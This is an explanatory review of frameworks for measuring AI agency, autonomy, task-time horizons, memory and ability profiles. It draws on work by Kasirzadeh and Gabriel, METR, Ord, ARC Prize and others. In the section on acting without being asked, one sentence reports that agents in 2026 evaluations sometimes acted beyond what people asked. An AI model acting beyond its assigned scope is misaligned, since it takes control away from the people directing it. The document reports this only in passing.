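Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, divide agency into four dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction or control. Efficacy is the ability to perceive an environment and affect it. Goal complexity is how complicated the goals are that a system can form or pursue, and generality is the range of tasks and roles in which it works well. Each dimension has levels from 0 to 5:

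| Level | Autonomy | Efficacy (examples) | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as a person dictates | Only observes | No goal | No task |
| 1 | Does one task automatically | Small effects in a simulation | One goal, pursued directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Does several tasks, with a person ready to take over | Small effects by way of people | One goal that takes a more complex sequence of actions | Closely related tasks, such as board games |
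| 3 | Does most tasks, but needs input on critical decisions | Small physical effects | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals | Several domains that need different abilities |
| 4 | Does all tasks in certain circumstances | Substantial, lasting physical effects | Balances and sequences many subgoals, some of them difficult | Most domains of human cognitive work |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Near-complete control of a physical environment | Generates its own goals without limit and interprets vague ones | All human cognitive tasks |

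The efficacy level combines a ranking of a system's effects (constrained, intermediate or comprehensive) with a ranking of its environment (simulated, mediated by people, or physical). Each step up in either ranking adds one level, so constrained effects on the physical world receive the same level as comprehensive control of a simulation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the levels as heuristics and say the weighting may need to change for particular uses.

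A profile describes a model in a particular setup. Giving the same model new tools can raise its efficacy, and adding memory may let it handle more complex goals.

### A thermostat, a chess engine, a chatbot and a coding agent

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, and a Waymo self-driving car. In the table below, the chess engine has AlphaGo's scores, the chatbot has ChatGPT-3.5's, and the coding agent has Claude's, except that its autonomy is one level higher because its user leaves it to work alone for hours. The thermostat's scores come directly from the definitions.

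| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Chess engine | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Chatbot that answers one question | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Coding agent that works for hours | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The coding agent dominates the other three, but none of those three dominates another. The thermostat has more efficacy than the chess engine because it heats a real room, while the engine can plan a longer sequence of actions. The chatbot is far more general than the engine, but it relies more on a person to start tasks and check the results.

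The thermostat's autonomy level is debatable. It automates a single task, which fits level 1, but it also does everything its makers designed it to do without oversight, which seems to fit level 5. At level 5 it would no longer rank below the coding agent. The levels refer to "all tasks" without specifying which ones, so a very simple system can score highly because it has few tasks to do.

### High competence with little agency

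Neuropsychologists look for a double dissociation when they want to know whether two abilities are separate. If one patient can understand speech but not produce it, and another can produce it but not understand it, then neither ability depends entirely on the other. Either patient alone would be weaker evidence, because the lost ability might just be the harder one. For machines, a double dissociation would require one system with high competence and little agency, and another with considerable agency and little competence.

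Many systems are highly competent but have little agency. AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein structures extremely well but takes no other action.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that even superhuman capability across all subjects could take this form. In outline:

1. AI is useful because it provides services, such as translation or engineering design.
2. Developing a new service is also a task, and AI can do more and more of it.
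3. A collection of services that includes the development of new ones could eventually cover nearly any task people want done.
4. The collection would then have general intelligence, although nothing in it need pursue a broad goal of its own.

LessWrong, an online forum, defines a service in Drexler's sense as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A superhuman translator would qualify, even though it would need detailed knowledge of engineering, history and science. Drexler accepts that AI could speed up its own development, much as Good predicted, but expects the improvement to come from many research tools rather than from one machine that redesigns itself.

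The popularity of coding agents is at most weak evidence against him, because an agent that spends three hours fixing a bug and then stops is highly autonomous but still provides a bounded service. The evidence would be stronger if customers mostly wanted systems with open-ended goals, such as earning as much money as possible.

Coordination is a bigger difficulty, because a person or program has to choose the services, combine them and notice when the plan has failed. If people do this, the collection doesn't need an agent, though people may become the slowest part of it. If a program does it for months at a time, that program may have a great deal of agency even if every service it uses has very little. Drexler acknowledges that researchers need to study how to prevent agent-like behavior from emerging in such collections.

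His argument therefore makes it plausible that advanced capability doesn't require a unified agent. It doesn't establish that developers will do without one.

### Considerable agency with little competence

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can make trades worth millions of dollars. Suppose the first gives excellent advice and the second has poor judgment. The second still has more autonomy and efficacy, because its owner has given it access to the account. A more competent system can therefore rank lower on these two dimensions of agency than a less competent one.

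The result doesn't extend to goal complexity and generality, because both already include competence. A system is highly general only if it does many kinds of task successfully. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest estimating goal complexity from how long people need for the tasks a system can reliably do, a measure close to METR's time horizon. Any agency also requires some competence. A program that traded at random could lose a fortune, but it wouldn't be pursuing a goal.

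The philosopher Luciano Floridi's view sounds like this half of the dissociation. Floridi (2023) argues in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* that language models are a new form of agency, in which engineers have separated the ability to act from "the need to be intelligent, understand, reflect, consider or grasp anything". But *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of a talk by Floridi, says he thinks "successful agency" has been separated from intelligence. An agent that succeeds is competent, and since it achieves goals by using information, it would even be intelligent to some degree by Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition.

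Floridi's thesis is therefore mainly about understanding. He thinks a system can act effectively without understanding what it is doing. The thermostat is a clear example. But it is probably too strong to say that language models don't understand "anything", since those in Zhang's experiment could apply an unfamiliar law of motion within one area of physics.

In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, the philosopher van Lier rejects Floridi's view that language models lack intelligence, and questions whether they are agents at all. On van Lier's narrower definition, an agent must be something that things can be "up to". In 2004, Floridi and Sanders had proposed much looser criteria, requiring a system to be interactive, autonomous and adaptive. *From AI to Octopi and Back* objects that an octopus's tentacles meet all three criteria without being agents.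 On a graded account, one can say that a tentacle has some autonomy and efficacy without deciding whether it is an agent.

### Whether intelligence needs agency to grow

*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025, updated July 2026), a University of Michigan working paper, argues that agency is central to how systems become more intelligent. It describes agency as a profile of seven capacities: representing the environment, pursuing goals, forming expectations about the value of actions, choosing between actions, planning, learning from the results, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva ranks low on this profile. It can't plan, but it swims toward light, dodges threats and finds a place to settle on a reef.

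Their main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent acts on an expectation of what will happen.
2. If the result is different, the agent can correct the expectation, so every action is also an experiment.
3. Better expectations allow it to solve more problems in more environments.
4. Intelligence and agency therefore evolved together in animals, each supporting the other.
5. AI research should increasingly rely on agency for the same reasons.

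Their main AI example is AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers reported that it played better as they removed human input.

The argument explains well why agency and intelligence go together in animals. An animal that never acted would starve, and it has no written record of other animals' experience to learn from. Neither limit applies to AI systems. Much of a language model's knowledge comes from text that people wrote, often about things they had done, so the agency that helped produce that knowledge was human.

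Developers can also separate learning from using what a system has learned, a distinction Drexler emphasizes. To learn, AlphaZero had to choose moves. After training, the same network could evaluate positions for a human player who chooses every move, so it would lose most of its autonomy while keeping much of its competence.

Chai and Railton suggest that a system solves problems for itself, rather than by chance or outside manipulation, partly because it adjusts to feedback from its own actions. They don't claim that every capable system is an agent, and they acknowledge that people don't usually consider AlphaFold one. If intelligence requires this adjustment to feedback by definition, then it can't exist without agency. AlphaFold would then lack intelligence however good its predictions were, and the disagreement would be about what to call its ability.

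Intelligence and agency developed together in animals, and acting is a powerful way for machines to learn, but neither fact shows that the two are inseparable. The case for agency is strongest for skills that nobody has recorded in enough detail for a machine to learn from the records, such as a household robot's handling of unfamiliar objects. For these skills, acting may be the only practical way to learn.

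In *Artificial Agency Program*, Csaky (2026) hypothesizes that when an agent has limited resources, changes that help it learn to predict its surroundings will usually help it control them too, and vice versa. Better prediction with no gain in control on important tasks would count against this hypothesis. Csaky expects exceptions, including things that are easy to predict but impossible to control.

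Another experiment could test whether choosing actions matters for learning. Researchers could let one system choose its own actions and train an identical system on a recording of everything the first one saw and did. If both learned equally well, the experience would matter but not the choosing. If the first learned more, agency would help with learning, though a system might not need it to use the skill once learned.

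### Acting without being asked

Most AI agents start work when someone gives them a task. Presgraves (2026), in *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, tries to measure whether a system also acts when nobody has asked it to. The scale covers seven dimensions: cognitive autonomy, temporal persistence, environmental agency, social agency, creative agency, self-awareness and goal formation. It concerns only behavior, so a high score for self-awareness doesn't imply consciousness. Each dimension has six levels:

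- **0, Dormant:** does nothing without direct input.
- **1, Responsive:** reacts only to explicit triggers.
- **2, Conditioned:** follows fixed rules or schedules.
- **3, Contextual:** adapts to its surroundings within set limits.
- **4, Self-Directed:** starts actions from its internal state and sets its own subgoals.
- **5, Sovereign:** sets and revises its own goals.

Presgraves gives every dimension two scores. The Active score covers periods when a user has set a task or is talking to the system, and the Ambient score covers idle periods. To reach level 4 on the Ambient score, a system must pass the Idle-Gap Test, in which the evaluator removes all prompts, schedules and outside events and checks whether the system still does anything that comes from its internal state. Scheduled work counts as level 2, and a flexible response to an outside event counts as level 3.

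These are the averages across the seven dimensions for the six systems that Presgraves scored:

| System | Type | Active | Ambient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airi | Companion | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| Hermes Agent | Task agent | 2.43 | 1.86 |
| Manus 1.6 Max | Task agent | 2.43 | 0.71 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | Task agent | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| Siri | Assistant | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5 Pro) | Assistant | 1.57 | 0.86 |

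The three task agents did a good deal on their own during a task, but between tasks they did only scheduled work. Only Airi passed the Idle-Gap Test.

Nobody has yet validated the scale independently. Presgraves, Airi's developer, did all the scoring, so we don't know whether other raters would give similar scores. Airi's score draws on about eleven months of use, while the others rely mainly on public documentation and product behavior as of May 2026. Presgraves discloses all this and warns that the averages treat ordinal levels as if they were equally spaced.

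Airi's result also depends on whether the timer that regularly wakes it counts as a schedule. Presgraves treats the timer as mere machinery because Airi's internal state determines what happens next, and nobody could predict the activity from the timer alone. A rater who called it a schedule would limit the affected scores to 2. If all six of Airi's Ambient 4s became 2s, its average would fall to 2.14, not far above Hermes Agent's. The rule may also be too broad. Read literally, it would cover a program that printed a pseudorandom number every hour, since the program's internal state determines the number and nobody could predict it from the timer alone.

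In 2026 evaluations, agents sometimes acted beyond what people had asked them to do. A test of idle periods can't detect this while a system is working on a task, and Presgraves concedes that the Active band has no equally strict test of self-direction.

Presgraves treats time horizons and self-initiated behavior as separate by definition, because a model can complete very long tasks and still do nothing until someone gives it one. The Agentic Capabilities axis in the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's analysis also measures success at assigned tasks, not initiative. ChatGPT's scores fit this distinction. Its Active average is slightly below Siri's, although Presgraves describes ChatGPT's underlying model as highly capable. The gap comes from a one-level difference on a single dimension, so a second rater's scores could easily erase it. OpenAI could also change ChatGPT's score without changing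 the model, by building a product around it that starts more actions on its own.

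## Persistence

Presgraves's scale has a dimension for persistence over time, but the word covers three different properties:

- Sustained effort means continuing with a long task until it is done.
- Retention means keeping what one has learned and using it later.
- Identity means remaining the same individual.

In a healthy adult, sustained effort, memory and identity occur together. An engineer who spends a month designing a bridge keeps working at it, remembers in the last week what she worked out in the first, and is the same person throughout. Brain damage can separate these abilities from one another. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could still concentrate and hold a conversation, but he formed almost no lasting memories of new events.

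AI systems routinely have one kind of persistence without another. A coding agent can finish a job that would take an engineer five hours and begin the next with no record of it. A chatbot may store its user's preferences for years but never work on anything longer than a single reply. A pocket calculator remains the same calculator for decades without working at a task or learning anything.

### The 50% and 80% horizons

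The time horizon is the best-known measure of sustained effort, although it measures how long a task takes people, not how long a system keeps working. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents typically finish tasks several times faster than people do. A task also counts as long only if its parts depend on one another. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

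METR also reports an 80% horizon, the task length at which it predicts that a model will succeed four times in five. The gap between the two horizons shows how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a very simple rule for it. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, however far it has got. If its 50% horizon is *h*, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is:

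P(*t*) = (1/2)<sup>*t*/*h*</sup>

The horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The chance of success is 80% for tasks about 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon (ln 0.8/ln 0.5), and 99% for tasks about a seventieth as long. Ord reasoned that a long task is a chain of steps that must all succeed, which would also mean that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes.

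The rule fitted Claude 3.7 Sonnet fairly well, but it is a long way out for some later models:

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant rate | 80% horizon reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | at least 5 hours 9 minutes | 3 hours 6 minutes |

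The Opus figures come from METR's original set of tasks and were reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The model's 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models, so its record 50% horizon came from longer tasks. The 80% figure for Mythos Preview comes from the revised set and appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours on that set unreliable, so the true gap for Mythos Preview could be larger than the table shows.

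### Ord's change of mind

Hamilton (2026) fitted a curve with one more parameter, *k*, which lets the failure rate change as tasks get longer. In terms of the 50% horizon, it is:

P(*t*) = (1/2)<sup>(*t*/*h*)<sup>*k*</sup></sup>

If *k* is 1, this is Ord's original rule. If *k* is below 1, the failure rate falls with length, and if *k* is above 1, it rises. Every model came out below 1. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted that the rate is probably not constant. He put *k* at about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people. These are the success rates that each value implies for agents and people with the same 50% horizon:

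| | One eighth of the horizon | At the horizon | Eight times the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate (*k* = 1) | 92% | 50% | 0.4% |
| AI agents (*k* = 0.6) | 82% | 50% | 9% |
| People (*k* = 0.37) | 73% | 50% | 22% |

The bottom row agrees with METR's data on people, who succeeded on about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half and more than 20% of those that take 12 hours. With a constant failure rate, they would succeed on only 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks, since 12 hours is eight half-lives. (Ord's first paper incorrectly gives this figure as 6.25%.) So people with the same horizon as an agent would be worse than the agent at short tasks and better at very long ones.

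Opus 4.5's reported 80% horizon was 27 minutes, between the 44 or so expected with *k* at 0.6 and the 14 or so expected with the human value. Ord had expected the model to have a *k* closer to the human value, and was "pretty puzzled" when Hamilton's estimate put it with the other agents, a result he suspects is due to noise.

Part of the gap comes from failures on easy tasks, which flatten METR's curve, as in Lewis's test with Claude Opus 4.6, and also lower the 80% horizon. When METR (2026), in a research note from March, counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6, the model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Other reasonable curves raised the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100% and lowered their 50% horizons by up to 35%. If both changes applied in full to Opus 4.5, its 80% horizon would be 54 minutes and its 50% horizon 188 minutes, a ratio of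 0.29, which is close to Ord's original prediction. This probably overstates the effect, since the choice of curve mattered most for Opus 4.6. Still, a model that occasionally fails a one-minute task has a problem with reliability, which is different from being unable to keep going.

Estimates at higher standards of reliability are even less certain. Hamilton's curve fits the data about as well as METR's, but it gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) says a proper estimate would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no scoring errors.

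### Whether agents get safer as they go

The curve compares different tasks, so a mixture of easy and hard ones can produce a *k* below 1, as Ord noted in his first paper. A *k* below 1 therefore does not by itself show that an agent becomes less likely to fail with each hour it spends on a task, for example because it has corrected its early mistakes.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on half the tasks of every length, which suit it, and ten minutes on the rest. Its chance of failing per minute is constant within each task. Yet over the whole set, its 50% horizon is about 44 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 7 minutes, and a single half-life of 44 minutes would predict an 80% horizon twice as long. On ten-hour tasks the agent succeeds 25% of the time, while a single half-life of 44 minutes would predict less than 0.01%. It does better than predicted because the long tasks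 it completes are the ones that suit it, not because it becomes less likely to fail after the first hour.

Real agents behave somewhat like this. METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a *k* below 1 in METR's kind of data is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays level or even rises within each task. Repeated runs can help distinguish these cases. If the rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at an equally demanding two-hour task, because both involve two hours at the same failure rate. The single two-hour success is more likely than the two one-hour successes if the rate falls as the agent progresses, and less likely if it rises.

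METR runs each task several times, so Zhao could make the comparison. No model showed clear signs of a falling failure rate. In METR's original data, runs launched at different times suggested a rising rate for the five leading models, as if errors compounded. In the revised data, the same method worked for only five leading models, three of which showed a rise. When Zhao used all runs in that data, but only on tasks that people had been timed on, none of ten models showed a rise.

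These results assume that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a one-hour task resembles the first hour of a longer one. Neither assumption can be tested with the data. If long tasks are harder per minute, that alone would make the rate appear to rise. The work is also a single-author preprint for which AI assistants did much of the mathematics and drafting, so its estimates need an independent check. The logical point is much more secure, and it is enough to undercut the claim that agents settle into long tasks. To test that claim, researchers will have to stop the same task at several points and compare the results.

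### Weights, context and external memory

An agent that works for hours has to keep track of what it has found. A language model can draw on information from three places:

- The weights are the model's parameters. They hold whatever it learned in training, and in most products they stay the same while people use it.
- The context is the text and other material that the model processes to produce a reply. Anything in it can affect the reply, but the space is limited, and a new conversation usually starts without the old one.
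- External memory is a set of files or a database outside the model. The harness, or the model using a tool, saves notes there and later copies some of them back into the context.

People also have a limited short-term memory and a much larger long-term one, but experience passes from one to the other automatically. When a new colleague tells you her name, you may still know it next week. A model can use the name for the rest of the conversation and then lose it completely unless something saves it.

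Continual learning is the ability to keep learning from experience without losing earlier skills. The direct method is to keep training the weights, but new training tends to overwrite old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The same weights may also serve millions of people, so a mistake or a secret learned from one of them could reach the others. Developers can avoid both problems by leaving the weights alone and improving what goes into the context. Results on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 show how much difference this can make within a single task, though they don't measure learning that lasts from one task to the next.

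### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then act on them. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people can solve all of the games. Memory matters a great deal because a player who forgets what the last move revealed has to discover it again.

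ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses the company's own memory features. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it compacts a long conversation into a shorter form when space runs out. These are the scores at four settings for how much the model reasons:

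| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the difference at maximum effort is almost as large. The amount of reasoning matters a lot in the Standard harness, perhaps because the model has to reconstruct so much at each turn, but hardly matters with the Provider Adapter. On the games that Astra solved in both, the Provider Adapter runs were about 3.7 times faster and used half as many tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

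OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. With retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

The memory system doesn't explain all of Astra's success. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's 7.8% should be compared with Astra's 62.7%, because both scores come from the Standard harness. Even if better memory had tripled Sol's score on these games, the score would have been only about 23%. Astra also seems to write better notes. ARC Prize says Astra invented a compact algebraic shorthand for a game's objects, its rules and the model's remaining plans. Deciding what to write down is an ability of the model, and the Standard harness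 tests it.

Neither figure measures the model alone, because even the Standard harness supplies a notebook. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that if a man with failing memory relies on a notebook the way other people rely on their brains, the notebook is part of his memory. By the same reasoning, the Provider Adapter would be part of the test-taker, and 99.9% would be Astra's real score. This view is more natural for a customer, who buys the model and its memory together. A researcher comparing two companies' models on their own needs the Standard harness, or a second score with the memory systems swapped.

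It is harder to decide which harness allows the fairer comparison with people. People keep their train of thought between moves, which favors the Provider Adapter, but ARC Prize's participants had no scratch pad, and the Standard harness gives the model one. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should manage under the Standard conditions anyway. Both harnesses also concern memory within a game. People tried about nine games in a session and could carry a hunch from one to the next, whereas ARC Prize describes the model's notes as lasting throughout one environment. A score of 99.9% therefore doesn't show that Astra would get better as it played more games.

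### What stays the same

To say that the same system remembered something, we need to know what counts as the same system. There are at least three candidates in a language model:

| Candidate | How long it lasts | How many exist at once |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Until the developer replaces them | One set, with many identical copies |
| A running instance | As long as particular hardware or a virtual server runs the model | Many, each of which may serve many users |
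| A conversation | As long as each reply builds on the earlier ones | One for each conversation |

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity attached to a thread of conversational memory. He calls it a "quasi-agent", roughly something that we can interpret as having beliefs and desires whether or not it has a mind. Different machines may produce successive replies, but this need not break the thread, just as a phone call remains the same call when it passes from one mast to the next.

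The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting conversation partner is an illusion. Ten separate processes might help produce one user's AI "friend" while also producing millions of characters for other people, so nothing that produces the friend is dedicated to that user. Birch rejects the reply that connected memories are enough for the partner to persist, which he associates with the philosopher Derek Parfit's account of personal identity. Murray Shanahan, a cognitive scientist, describes a conception that starts from the model's weights. It treats the model as an abstract mathematical object that does nothing until a computer runs it, and then appears as many simultaneous instances, each a separate candidate for being a self.

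Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds the search for the physical location of an LLM conversation partner reasonably interesting but ultimately a dead end. That seems right if the aim is to use engineering facts to decide between accounts of what the partner is, because all sides can agree about which machine did what. The choice of account still has practical consequences. When a developer keeps a companion program's memory files but replaces the underlying model, it is the same companion if identity follows the memories and a new one if identity follows the weights.

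A user can also copy a conversation halfway through and continue it in two ways, which is impossible with a person's life. Both versions have an equal claim to the shared past. *The Artificial Self* gives the example of an AI in a negotiation that the other side can roll back. If the AI pushes back, its opponent can learn from the response, return to an earlier point and use that knowledge against a version that doesn't remember the exchange. A human negotiator can ordinarily count on both sides having been through the same exchanges.

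Comparing a model with people on one scale assumes that each score belongs to a single continuing subject. When a person scores well on a test, the same person took every section, will remember taking them, and later does the job. METR launches six independent runs for each task, and a model's horizon summarizes the results of many runs that share weights but no memories. In one respect this makes the score more useful than a person's, because an employer can run as many copies of the model as it likes. But the weights, which stay in use for months, don't change as the model works, so anything it learns on the job is kept only within a conversation that may end within hours.

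METR says its human times are closest to what a new hire or a freelance contractor would need, since both start without knowing the project. An agent that matches a new hire on their first day may therefore be at human level by this measure. After a year, the person will know the codebase, the customers and which colleague to ask, but an agent without a memory system that works over months will still lack this knowledge.

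## Describing a system by a profile of abilities

An ability profile scores each of a system's abilities separately instead of combining them into one number. An agent that matches a new hire on the first day but keeps nothing it learns would score high on skill and low on lasting memory. A single score would fall somewhere in between.

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023), which introduced six levels from "No AI" to "Superhuman", was an early step toward profiles. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier paper as treating intelligence as multidimensional and requiring systems to be both highly capable and highly general. Under this framework, a chess engine can be superhuman but narrow, and a chatbot can be general but only "Emerging". But these two dimensions don't show what a system is good or bad at, so two general systems at the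 same level could fail at completely different things. More recent proposals use nine, ten or 18 dimensions.

### Ten domains and one total

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. They take their dimensions from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which psychologists built from more than a century of factor analyses and which most major intelligence tests now follow. Each of the ten domains is worth 10 points:

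| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5's 30-point gain came from seven of the ten domains. The scores did not change for speed or for memory retrieval, which includes avoiding made-up answers. Both models scored zero for memory storage, the ability to learn something from recent experience and keep it.

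The total score doesn't show this gap. A model with full marks in the other nine domains would score 90% and still be unable to retain anything new it learned.

Hendrycks and colleagues count a system as AGI only if it scores 100%, with full marks in every domain, so the equal weights don't affect their definition. They do affect every lower total. If general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted as one domain instead of three, GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to 47% and GPT-4's from 27% to 19%. Whether GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI therefore depends on how abilities are divided into domains.

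In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed scores for only these two models. Anyone can test a newer model, because the definition specifies kinds of task rather than a fixed dataset, but testers who choose different questions may get different totals.

### A sample of adults as the yardstick

Burnell's team at Google DeepMind also divides general intelligence into ten parts, though not the same ten. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these. The team counts knowledge of the world as part of memory and does not treat mathematics as a separate faculty.

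The researchers propose three stages of evaluation:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The questions should be private, so that the system can't have seen them in training, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks to a large sample of adults, with the same instructions, answer format and access to tools.
3. For each faculty, report the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms.

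The sample should represent adults with at least a high school education. This is a more exact human baseline than "a well-educated adult", and percentiles avoid having to decide how many points on a memory test equal one point on a reasoning test. However, percentiles can't distinguish between two systems that both outscore everyone in the sample.

Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median in all ten faculties as able to match at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but the half may be made up of different people each time. If scores follow a bell curve and every two faculties correlate at 0.5, which is close to the average for human ability tests, a system exactly at the median in every faculty would beat only about one person in 11 at all ten. Only about one person in 11 would be above the median in all ten, so the profile of a machine that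 is "average at everything" would be much less common among people than the phrase suggests.

The researchers' published profiles describe hypothetical systems, because many of the tests don't exist yet. In an announcement of the framework under the same title, Burnell and Kelly (2026) offered $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five abilities with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

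Burnell and colleagues would test a complete system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and users never use the model alone. They accept the awkward consequence that a better harness makes a model more intelligent, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. For example, a harness that saves notes and retrieves them months later could raise a system's memory score.

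### Levels assigned by experts

In 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, published a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators, a set of nine scales. Seven cover mental abilities: language, vision, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, metacognition (grouped with critical thinking) and memory (grouped with knowledge and learning). The other two, for handling objects and for robots, cover physical skills, which Hendrycks and colleagues leave out.

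Each scale has five levels, which the OECD describes in words. At level 1 for language, a system matches keywords, and at level 5 it recognizes tone and humor and can learn any language from a small amount of data. Experts reviewed benchmarks and example systems and judged which level the technology had reached. They put the models behind ChatGPT at about level 3 for language and Apple's Siri at level 2. These ratings date from the time of GPT-4o, so they are of little use for judging models from 2026.

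The OECD's scales themselves have several dimensions. Social interaction, for example, has seven, including embodiment, social memory and social problem solving. ChatGPT with GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO both scored level 2, but for nearly opposite reasons. ChatGPT had a good social memory but no body or sense of identity, while AIBO had a body and a basic identity but was worse at solving social problems. On the problem-solving scale, language models could process problems described in everyday language, a level 3 skill, but the kinds of problem they could handle were closer to level 1.

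Dividing intelligence into nine parts has not solved the problem of uneven abilities here, because a system's abilities can also be uneven within each part. Someone who rates ChatGPT and AIBO at the same level for social interaction has to weigh memory against embodiment, much as someone who gives a machine a single intelligence score has to weigh arithmetic against translation.

### Rating what each task demands

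ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels, starts from the tasks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues set out the method in a 2025 preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, and published a revised version under the same title in *Nature* in 2026. The team includes José Hernández-Orallo, who developed universal psychometrics.

ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities, such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and working out what other people think. Five cover areas of knowledge, such as the natural sciences. The other two, atypicality and volume, cover features that make a question harder without requiring another ability. A question is atypical if anything like it is unlikely to have appeared in the model's training data. Volume is high if a question has a lot to get through. Ten easy sums take no more mathematical skill than one,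 but they give ten chances to make a mistake. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

The method works as follows:

1. For each scale, the researchers write a rubric that describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above, with three example questions per level.
2. GPT-4o uses the rubrics to rate every question on every scale.
3. The model under test answers all the questions.
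4. For each scale, the researchers keep only the questions whose other demands are no higher than the demand on that scale. They then fit a curve to show how success falls as the demand rises.
5. The model's ability on the scale is the level at which it would succeed half the time.

Zhou and colleagues applied this to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and to 15 language models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with the consensus of five of the researchers, averaging 0.86 on an index where values above 0.7 usually count as good.

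One of Meta's Llama models had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and got 62% of the relevant questions right. Its score would fall below 40% if someone filled the test with level 5 questions, but its ability would stay at 4.3 because its success rate at each level would not change. This stability is the main advantage of measuring ability over taking an average score, which depends on how many hard questions the test includes.

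The ratings also help show what existing benchmarks measure. Zhou and colleagues checked whether each of 20 benchmarks covered a wide range of demands on the abilities it claimed to test and made only low demands on other abilities. None did both. A benchmark of medical calculations, for instance, depended mostly on whether a model could find the right details in a long text.

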